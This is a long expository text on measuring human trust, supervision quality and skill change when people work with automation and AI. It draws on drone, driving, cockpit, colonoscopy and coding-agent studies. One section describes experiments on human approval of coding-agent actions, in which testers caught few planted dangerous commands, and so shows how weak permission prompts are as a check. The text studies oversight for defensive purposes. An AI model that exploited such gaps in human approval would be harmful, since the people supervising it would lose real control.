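Frequent questions about trust take operators' time and attention away from the task. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) analysed an experiment in which 39 people steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. Participants could see only one of the two tasks at a time. After each of 100 trials, they rated the drones' reliability, their trust and their confidence, giving 300 ratings in about an hour. A crew with a minute to decide whether to fire can't stop to answer such questions.

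Operators can instead choose when to answer, as they did in Hartzler and colleagues' tornado search. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people directed a robot arm that sorted cargo on a simulated space station, with a trust slider beside the video. This removes the interruptions, but a slider that stays still is hard to interpret, because the operator's trust may not have changed or the operator may have been too busy to move it.

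### A model of gains and losses

If testers could predict how trust responds to each success and failure, they could ask less often and fill in the gaps. Guo and Yang's model does this with two running totals:

Trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. The starting values of a and b represent the operator's attitude before the first trial. For most participants, the amount that best fitted their ratings was larger for failures than for successes.

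In this invented example, an operator's trust is a ÷ (a + b), where each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 3 to b. The operator starts with a = 8 and b = 2, so trust is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80. One failure lowers it to 8 ÷ 13, or about 0.62. The next success raises it only to 9 ÷ 14, or about 0.64. Trust returns to 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80 only after 12 successes in a row following the failure.

The number of successes needed for a full recovery depends on how high trust was before the failure:

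Successes needed = (amount a failure adds ÷ amount a success adds) × trust ÷ (1 − trust)

At 0.80 this gives 3 × 4 = 12, and at 0.95 it gives 3 × 19 = 57. A test that stages a failure near the end may therefore finish long before a highly trusting operator has regained trust, and the final rating will depend as much on the timing of the failure as on the quality of the system.

Each failure lowers trust less as an operator gains experience. An operator who has reached a = 80 and b = 20 also has a trust of 0.80, but one failure lowers it only to 80 ÷ 103, or 0.78. Returning to 0.80 still takes 12 successes. Testers who stage the same failure for a novice and a veteran should expect a much smaller drop from the veteran, and shouldn't conclude from this alone that the veteran has stopped paying attention.

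If the system's success rate stays the same, the model's trust score eventually settles. With a success rate of 90% and the weights above, it settles at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 3) = 0.75. At 70% it settles at about 0.44. An operator who gives failures extra weight will therefore always settle on a trust score below the system's success rate. The lower score could be sensible if a failure does more harm than a success does good, so a tester can't call 0.75 too low without knowing how much harm a failure does.

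Trust need not fall over a long period, even if each failure lowers it by more than each success raises it. In the worked example, trust holds at 0.80 as long as the system fails no more than once in 13 trials. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports a similar pattern, in which larger losses per failure did not lead to larger losses overall. The study simulated both the humans and the robots, so it shows the consequences of such rules for updating trust, not how people behave.

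### Where the model works and where it fails

Guo and Yang tested the model on one participant at a time, after estimating typical starting values and weights from the other 38. The model also used the participant's ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth rating after that. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the earlier models, because Guo and Yang limited all three to the drones' record of successes and failures, and the least accurate one was designed to use the operator's behaviour as well.

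The results suggest that testers can ask for trust ratings much less often without losing much accuracy. The model's typical error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. After the first ten trials, the first schedule interrupts the operator about 45 times and the second three times. Guo and Yang consider 25 trials too wide a gap, and their plot of one participant shows the prediction drifting away from the real ratings and jumping back whenever a new one arrives. A tester who wants to know how far trust fell after a particular failure should ask for a rating soon after it rather than rely on the model.

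The model did not fit everyone. Four participants, whom Guo and Yang call disbelievers, reported almost no trust throughout, whatever the drones did. Others, whom they call oscillators, reported trust that rose and fell in ways the drones' performance did not explain. An average curve would hide both groups, so testers need to look at individual curves too.

In this model, trust depends only on the totals of events, not on their order. An operator who sees a single failure in the first trial has the same trust after 100 trials as one who sees it in the fiftieth. But Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the timing of a drop in reliability affects both trust and how people divide control between themselves and a robot.

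Operators may also judge the system by their own performance. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people operate a robot whose autonomy became unreliable at different points in the run. The drops in reliability affected people's trust and how often and when they switched control modes. In a regression analysis, participants' trust was tied more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance, so a model that counts only the robot's successes and failures leaves out the stronger influence.

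It also leaves out what operators hear from each other. For example, a pilot may distrust an autonomous wingman because of a story from another squadron. *TIP* (2023) extends the same kind of model to teams of several people and robots. It borrows from the reputation systems that let a buyer judge a seller they have never dealt with.

Guo and Yang list other assumptions in their model that often don't hold in real work: the system's ability never changes, each result is a plain success or failure, and the operator learns the result immediately. Their participants also had all 100 trials in one sitting, so the data can't show what happens to trust overnight or during a month's leave.

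### When feedback leaves the rating unchanged

In the model, trust changes a little after every trial. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) report in *The Belief Update Gate* that real ratings often don't change at all. They reanalysed their earlier experiment on how people revise their beliefs about an AI.

The 240 participants each did ten trials of each of three tasks: finding grammar errors, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. In each trial they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating measures belief about the AI's performance, which is the part of trust that feedback ought to change most directly. The experiment produced 7,200 ratings.

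The researchers compared each change with what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, would recommend:

Recommended belief = (S × starting belief + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures)

S is how much evidence the starting belief is worth. Where possible, the researchers estimated it by asking people beforehand what they would believe after a single success or failure. In many of the other cases, they set it at 10. With a starting belief of 0.80 and S = 10, the formula is the same as Guo and Yang's with a = 8 and b = 2, except that successes and failures count equally. One failure would lower the belief to 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73, and four successes after that would bring it back to 0.80.

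On average, people changed their ratings in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula recommended (a slope of 0.494). The average was low largely because 67.3% of the ratings did not change at all (76.4% changed by less than five points). Among the ratings that did change, the slope was 0.949, close to the recommended amount, so the low average does not necessarily mean that people learn slowly from feedback.

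These patterns can produce the same average. Suppose the formula gives a fall of eight points. If two operators each lower their ratings by four, the average fall is four. If one lowers the rating by eight and the other doesn't change it, the average is also four, but only one of them seems to need help. Biswas and colleagues use "belief update gate" for this split between whether a rating moves and how far it moves. They warn that 0.949 doesn't prove that people reason almost perfectly once they pay attention, because the calculation includes only ratings that moved.

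The gap between expectation and result strongly predicted whether a rating changed. Someone who gives the AI a 90% chance of being right is 10 points away from a success and 90 points away from a failure. In the researchers' statistical model, that 80-point difference makes the odds of a changed rating almost three times as high after the failure. Ratings also changed slightly more often in the first three trials of a task (36% to 37%) than in later ones (about 29% to 33%), perhaps because by then people had settled on an opinion or were tired of the question.

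A person's belief may change even when their rating doesn't. Under the formula, a success at 0.80 with S = 10 justifies a rise of less than two points, so a rational person who rounds to the nearest five would leave the slider where it was. The researchers fitted a model of people who learn but round their answers, and it predicted no change in 67.2% of cases, almost exactly the observed rate. Because the model had adjustable settings for each participant and task, the match doesn't prove that people rounded, but it shows that rounding could explain many of the unchanged ratings.

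Rounding is a less convincing explanation for the people who never moved the slider in 30 trials. They had seen results as surprising as everyone else's. Their beliefs started and finished about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, while the others reduced their error from about 31 points to 21. Testers probably can't identify such people in advance with a background questionnaire, because AI literacy, enjoyment of thinking and a general tendency to trust automation did not predict whose ratings would stay flat across a task.

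Biswas and colleagues distinguish three ways in which calibration can fail after feedback:

- The rating doesn't change. More of the same feedback may not help, and they suggest trying a running summary of the AI's record or a prompt to reflect on it.
- The rating changes in the right direction, but by too little.
- The rating changes, but what the person relies on does not. The person may need clearer guidance on what to do with the new belief.

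They did not test these remedies, and their data are weakest on reliance, since they did not model beliefs and decisions together. A study of automated driving shows how trust ratings and behaviour can differ. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) had 42 people watch 30 videos in which a driver might need to take over from the car. The automation's accuracy was 95%, 80% or 70%. Participants quickly adjusted their stated trust to match the accuracy, whether they had begun with too much trust or too little, but their behaviour still depended on where they had begun.

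The videos can't show how large this gap between ratings and behaviour would be on the road, where a late takeover can cause a crash, or whether months of driving would close it. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same drivers in their own cars and record when they switch the system on, where they look and how they respond when they need to take over.

### Supervising a coding agent over months

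Software companies have long records of how people supervise AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which reads files, edits code and runs commands. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user switched to automatic approval. Users could also interrupt it while it worked.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

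Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Between August and December 2025, interventions by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The figures compare groups of users with different amounts of experience rather than following each person over time. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Those people may have been more inclined to trust the agent from the start, and people who disliked it had probably stopped using it. The agent also improved during these months, which would justify some extra trust.

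Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The default setting pushed beginners towards approving each action, so some of the change may only reflect users learning that they could change the setting. Software is also unusually easy to check, because people can run it to see whether it works. A doctor or lawyer who supervised an AI this way might not find its mistakes so easily.

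### Complacency or better-targeted supervision?

A fall in approvals is worrying only if the approvals were catching mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that they catch few. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this proves little by itself because most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous actually ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command.

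Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their attention seems to have declined, although people who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may be overrepresented in the later figure. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. Even so, a catch rate this low makes it hard to assume that a beginner who approves each action manually is the more careful user.

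The experiment doesn't show that experienced users do better. They interrupt more often, which could mean that they notice more mistakes, but Anthropic's February analysis found that people interrupt for many other reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

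There is some evidence that people who know a task well delegate more and get better results. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical prompt from an expert led the agent to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions at intermediate level or above reached a verified success, such as a passing test, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not experience with the agent. An AI rated it from the session transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went well may therefore have made its user look more expert.

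To tell complacency from better-targeted supervision, testers need to know which mistakes people missed. In an invented example, an agent takes 100 actions, of which ten are harmful. A beginner reviews all 100 and stops two of the harmful ones. Some months later, two experienced users each review only 20:

| | Actions reviewed | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
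| Beginner | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Operator H | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Operator J | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Both experienced users have cut their reviews by 80%. Operator H has learned which actions are likely to be harmful and stops three times as many harmful actions as the beginner. Operator J's 20 reviews include only two harmful actions, the number expected from choosing at random, and J stops neither. J might still interrupt the agent more often than H, out of impatience when it is slow.

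To distinguish H from J, an approval log would also need to record how risky each action was, whether the user looked at the files or test results before deciding, and whether an interruption came before or after the damage. Researchers should follow the same people from their first sessions and compare tasks of similar difficulty. They should also count mistakes that people find when they review the finished code, since a user may skip the prompts because they plan to read everything at the end.

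Naturally occurring mistakes may be too rare or too well hidden for testers to count everything users missed. Testers can plant mistakes, as Anthropic did, but an altered permission prompt won't work on users who have switched the prompts off. For those users, testers have to put the mistake in the work itself, for example by deleting a safety check in a disposable copy of the project. They can then record whether the user interrupts, finds the mistake in the final review, or ships it.

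Changes in settings can also look like changes in trust. In August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic review the default for new sessions on several of its plans. A beginner who approves few actions after that date may only be using the default, so testers can't compare approval rates from before and after the change as if both reflected users' choices.

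## Do operators gain or lose skill, and how can a test tell?

An engineer who has supervised a coding agent for a year may have become much better at directing it and worse at writing code alone. To find out whether an operator has gained or lost skill, testers need to measure three things separately:

- Skill with the system is how well the operator does the task while the system is on. Testers measure it in aided trials.
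- Unaided skill is how well the operator does the task without the system. Testers measure it in unaided trials.
- Takeover skill is the ability to notice that the system is failing and to recover the task in time.

An unaided trial can't replace a test of takeover, because the operator knows from the start that the system is off. Suppose an aircraft descends halfway through a batch of images and a target-recognition model begins to miss vehicles. An analyst who searches well by eye may go through 20 images before realising that the model is missing any. Another may notice at once but search poorly after a year of little practice. Testers can tell these analysts apart only by staging a failure, and staged failures have to be rare so that analysts don't expect them.

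### Learning curves and forgetting

People usually get faster at a task with practice, but each repetition saves less time than the one before. Psychologists describe this pattern with the power law of practice:

Time on trial N = time on trial 1 ÷ N^b

The exponent b describes how quickly the person learns. If an analyst takes 100 seconds to search the first image and b is 0.3 (invented figures), every tenfold increase in practice roughly halves the time, to about 50 seconds for the tenth image, 25 for the hundredth and 13 for the thousandth. The law describes a typical curve, but one person's progress can be much more uneven, for example when they suddenly find a better way to search.

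An operator's place on the curve affects what a before-and-after test can show. A beginner's search time halves between the tenth and the hundredth image, even if the system contributes nothing. A veteran of 10,000 images who searches another 100 gets only about 0.3% faster. A veteran's unaided score should therefore barely change over a few months, and a clear fall suggests something has gone wrong. A beginner's score should rise, so even a flat score may be a bad sign.

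Skills also fade without practice. To measure how much people keep, testers train them to a set standard, wait, and test them again:

Share retained = (score after the gap − score before training) ÷ (score at the end of training − score before training)

If an analyst scores 40 before training, 80 at the end and 70 after three months without practice, they have retained 30 of the 40 points gained, or 75%. Testers should also record how much practice the analyst needs to get back to 80, since someone who needs only ten images is just rusty. Testers should report scores on the first few images after the gap separately, because a real takeover doesn't allow a warm-up.

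Some skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which researchers trained pilots to fly by instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks such as recalling procedures, keeping track of the next step and recognising abnormal situations. Unlike those pilots, operators who use automation keep working, so it is harder to predict what they will forget. Watching the system may be enough practice for some skills but not for others.

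### The smallest useful test

A test of skill change needs aided and unaided trials both before and after a period of use. It also needs a comparison group that takes the same tests but works without the system in between. In this invented example, analysts search images for six months with a model's help:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aided score | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Unaided score | 75 | 68 | −7 |
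| Aided minus unaided | 5 | 22 | +17 |

The analysts now get better results with the model and worse results without it, which makes the bottom row easy to misread. A tester who ran only the final trials would report that the model adds 22 points, but seven of those points come from the drop in the analysts' unaided score. The team scores 15 points higher than the analysts did alone at the start (90 − 75).

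The comparison group shows how much of each change would have happened anyway. Suppose its aided score rises from 80 to 83 and its unaided score from 75 to 77, perhaps because of six months' practice or because the second set of images was easier. Using the model is then estimated to raise the aided score by seven points (10 − 3) and lower the unaided score by nine (−7 − 2). Some of that loss is improvement that the analysts missed because they weren't searching by hand. A third group that did no searching would show whether supervising the model preserves more skill than doing nothing.

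Testers should assign people to the groups at random and use the same version of the model in both tests. They can also give half the analysts one set of images first and half the other, so that any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out. Even then, one analyst's results are weak evidence, because with 100 images in each unaided test, the standard error of the change is about six points, and a fall of seven could easily be chance.

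Testers also have to check that people in unaided trials really work without help. In a pilot study for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. If testers don't catch this kind of cheating, unaided scores will be too high and may hide a loss of skill.

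### Airline pilots without the automation

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flight hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along a programmed route. The researchers turned off different parts of the automation and counted errors that would matter in a real flight, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

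The pilots could still fly by hand. When they flew the arrival without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, they missed 15% of speed assignments. They missed 8% with full automation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised without these aids.

Errors did not rise steadily as the researchers removed automation. In the climb after an abandoned landing, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when they steered by the flight director, but 2 of 32 when they flew without it. Testers therefore can't assume that an operator who does well with full automation and with none will also do well with part of it.

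Navigation was much worse. When the pilots had to use radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no errors. All but one could still tune the equipment to a beacon, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. None of them practised this kind of navigation.

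The researchers also came close to testing takeover skill. Without telling the pilots, they turned off the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults:

| Hidden fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Pilots who cross-checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
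| Wrong heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| Wrong airspeed on all displays | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, so a test that scored only whether they noticed would have given them almost full marks. Their weakness was in what they did next. When the first stall warning came, 14 lowered the nose but only five added power. Half the pilots resolved the problem within two warnings, while the others had between four and 13. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised such problems in their airline's refresher training did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

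About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their cognitive skills unless they follow what the automation is doing. The correlations fit this explanation but can't prove it, especially with only 16 pilots.

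The study has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group with less experience of automation, so it can't show that they had lost skill. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in beacon navigation, so forgetting is the likely explanation there. Forgetting is a less certain explanation for the instrument faults, because three of the 16 did not report much initial training with puzzling readings, and the others may never have been good at handling them.

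### Colonoscopies after the arrival of AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) includes the earlier scores that the pilot study lacks. It examined records from four clinics in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. After the clinics introduced AI, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off, so the researchers could see how the same doctors performed without it.

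In the three months before AI was introduced, the 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall was not due to beginners failing to learn.

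When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. A hospital that looked only at the later months would conclude that the AI raised detection by 2.9 percentage points, but the assisted rate was still 3.1 points below the doctors' own rate before they began using AI. That shortfall was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients and doctors. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit found in randomised trials of AI may likewise come from doctors doing worse without it than they did before they started using it.

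The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the earlier one. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), says the extra work could explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues list the same problem among their study's limits. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from the waiting list.

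The patients may have been different too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas less than half as often in people under 60 (14.8%) as in older people (35.6%). When the researchers adjusted for age group and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the clinics introduced AI, almost the same as without the adjustment. They couldn't adjust for factors the clinics hadn't recorded, including how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the endoscope. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

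Regression to the mean may also have contributed. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall (12.1 points), which would be expected if its first three months had been unusually good. In The Hospitalist, the researchers argue that a decline in several clinics and among most of the doctors points to a real change in behaviour. But the suspension of screening was national, so a busier schedule could also have affected them all. The researchers could have settled much of this argument by also following clinics without AI over the same months.

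Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost the ability to recognise an adenoma. Three months is a short time to forget a skill after an average of 27.6 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Testers could check by showing the doctors recorded colonoscopies and asking them to mark every polyp. If the doctors did as well as before when they knew they were being scored, the problem would be attention in the clinic, which more training in recognising adenomas wouldn't fix.

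### Novices who never learn

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from "never-skilling", in which a novice never becomes good. Most experiments with generative AI concern novices.

In Shen and Tamkin's main study, 52 programmers who knew Python learned to use Trio, a library that lets a program run several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

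The gap was largest on debugging questions. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught people to debug. This is worrying for supervision, because people need debugging skill to find out why an AI's code doesn't work.

Programmers' scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the assistant. Four who had it write all their code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions about it scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the better scorers may simply have been keener to learn.

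*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of an AI assistant in school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school and four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot. Another used GPT Tutor, which gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers, and the rest had no AI.

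During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In an exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the pupils who had never had it. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Tutor removed nearly all of this harm but did not improve exam results. The aided scores therefore did not show what pupils could do alone. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI were also overly optimistic about their learning, so testers can't replace unaided trials by asking operators whether they have lost skill.

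Several studies from 2026 have found similar gaps. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 89% on a coding assignment, and 26 students without it scored 69%. On a quiz about their work, the AI group scored lower than the other group, both immediately afterwards (41% compared with 53%) and 48 hours later (39% compared with 52%). However, the students without AI spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks (11.4 minutes compared with 5.9), so extra study time may explain some of the difference in quiz scores.

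*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments on a more familiar skill. In one, 667 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant for the first 11. The researchers then removed the assistant and set three more problems. The comparison group had a sidebar of worked examples, which was also removed so that everyone saw a similar change of screen. People who had used AI did worse on the last three problems and gave up more readily. Eleven problems is too few for people to forget how to do fractions, so the drop more likely reflects reduced effort, which Budzyń and colleagues also suspect in the doctors they studied.

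*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes closer to the design needed to test operators, because participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who had asked for help ended at 3.42 correct answers a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask for help, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

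Most of these experiments measured how much people learned in a few minutes or a few lessons, and none shows that working with AI for years destroys a skill people already have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of them and concludes that they don't establish durable skill loss. It also cites a 2024 study in which AI improved immediate performance but had no detectable effect on later skill.

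### When AI help improves unaided scores

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite of the programming studies. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays without AI.

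The gains are modest. The first test had only five questions, so 7.2 points is about a third of a question. The study measured knowledge of a subject, not the ability to carry out a task under pressure.

The time limit may explain part of the disagreement with other studies. Contractor and Reyes point out that when people can stop as soon as they finish, AI may reduce learning just by shortening the work. In their study, both groups spent about the same time learning, but the AI group spent more of it reading and searching and less of it writing.

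The students also mostly used AI as a tutor. The researchers classified 61% of AI users as working with it, mainly to have concepts explained, and only 9% as having it do the work for them. In the unaided essays a week later, the students who had AI do the work did no better than those without AI. This fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers who asked for explanations learned more than those who had AI do the work. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, also found that people learned more mathematics with hints written by ChatGPT than with no help.

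Whether operators gain skill may also depend on their experience. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Junior lawyers may know too little to learn from a good draft, and may only be able to copy it. Testers should therefore report results for experienced and new operators separately, and record what operators ask the system to do as well as how often they use it.

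We lack evidence of how operators' skill changes in ordinary work over months or years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they can do without AI. An employer could fill part of this gap by testing staff unaided before they receive a new system and every few months afterwards.

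### When unaided skill matters for safety

Losing some skills matters little. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a programmer who has forgotten the syntax of a function can easily look it up. They tested debugging, code reading and conceptual knowledge, which people need to supervise AI-written code.

Average scores aren't enough to decide which skills operators should keep. In the example of the analysts, six months of use raised their score by ten points with the model and lowered it by seven without it. Their average score improves as long as the model is unavailable less than 59% of the time (10 ÷ 17). But mistakes during an outage may do far more harm than mistakes on an ordinary day. If the model is unavailable 1% of the time, the loss outweighs the gain only if a point matters more than about 141 times as much during an outage as on an ordinary day.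 A ratio that high would be absurd for an analyst who sorts archive photographs but could be reasonable for a pilot who has to land with faulty instruments.

Unaided skill matters most when the task can't stop and nobody else can take it over in time. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide can't call in an expert or look up what a descending Tornado jet looks like on radar. But an engineer whose coding agent is unavailable for an afternoon can usually wait. Unaided skill also matters less if there is a reliable backup that doesn't fail for the same reasons as the main system.

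Operators may need the skill even if the system never stops working, because they use it to judge the output. An analyst who can no longer tell a vehicle from a warm rock can't reject a false detection. Unaided trials are therefore worth keeping even when a system is almost always available. To choose which skills to test, testers can go through the list of failure modes and ask what the operator would have to do about each one. If a model misses vehicles at low camera angles, for example, they can test how well operators search low-angle images by eye.

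Practice is the obvious remedy for operators who have lost a skill they need. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice of cognitive skills such as navigation and diagnosing faults, and think computer-based simulators could provide it. They also suggest training pilots to monitor the automation more actively, but doubt that people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

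## How can changes in people be tracked while the system is changing too?

If an analyst scores 80 in January and 88 in July, the analyst may have learned something. But the developers may also have improved the model, longer days may have made the images easier to search, or the unit may have started allowing more time per image. Likewise, a score that stays at 80 may mean that nothing has changed, or that the model has improved while the analyst has stopped checking its output.

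An update can also make an operator's accurate understanding of a system wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developers then replace it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients, so she now trusts it in the wrong cases. If she took the same test of understanding before and after the update, her score would fall because the AI had changed, even though she had forgotten nothing.

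### Measuring what an update breaks

Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because it counts errors without regard to where they fall. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed measuring an update's compatibility with what users have already learned:

Compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. In this invented example, testers run the old and new versions of a target-recognition model on the same 100 images:

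| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the new version gets only 72 of the 80 images right that the old version did, so compatibility is 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90. Errors fall from 20 to 10, but eight of the remaining 10 are on images where operators had learned to rely on the model.

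A compatibility score of 0.90 is close to the minimum here. The new version makes only ten errors, so even if all of them were on cases the old version got right, the score would be 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875. If the new version's errors were unrelated to the old version's, the score would be about 0.90, the same as the new version's accuracy. Testers should therefore compare the score with the new version's accuracy as well as with 1.

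In the assembly-line game, accepting a right output gains 4 cents and accepting a wrong one loses 16, so those eight errors would halve an operator's earnings until they adapted to the update. An operator who knows exactly where the old version fails accepts its 80 right outputs and earns 320 cents. If they keep the same habits after the update, they gain 288 cents from 72 right outputs but lose 128 on eight wrong ones, which leaves 160. Once they know the new version's failures just as well, they earn 360.

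The researchers tested this in the same game. Participants judged 150 objects with help from the AI, Marvin, whose accuracy rose from 80% to 85% in an update halfway through. For one group, the pattern of Marvin's errors stayed the same. For a second, the update narrowed the pattern, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so it introduced no new errors. For a third, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right.

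Participants who got the incompatible update did worse than those who kept the original Marvin, even though the updated version was more accurate. The compatible update improved performance. According to *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, the incompatible update hurt performance because people had to relearn which cases Marvin got wrong, and their performance later settled again. Operators who get slower feedback than these participants would probably take longer to adapt. On the other hand, the game had simple error patterns and a heavy penalty for mistakes, and an update would do less harm to operators who had never learned where the old version failed.

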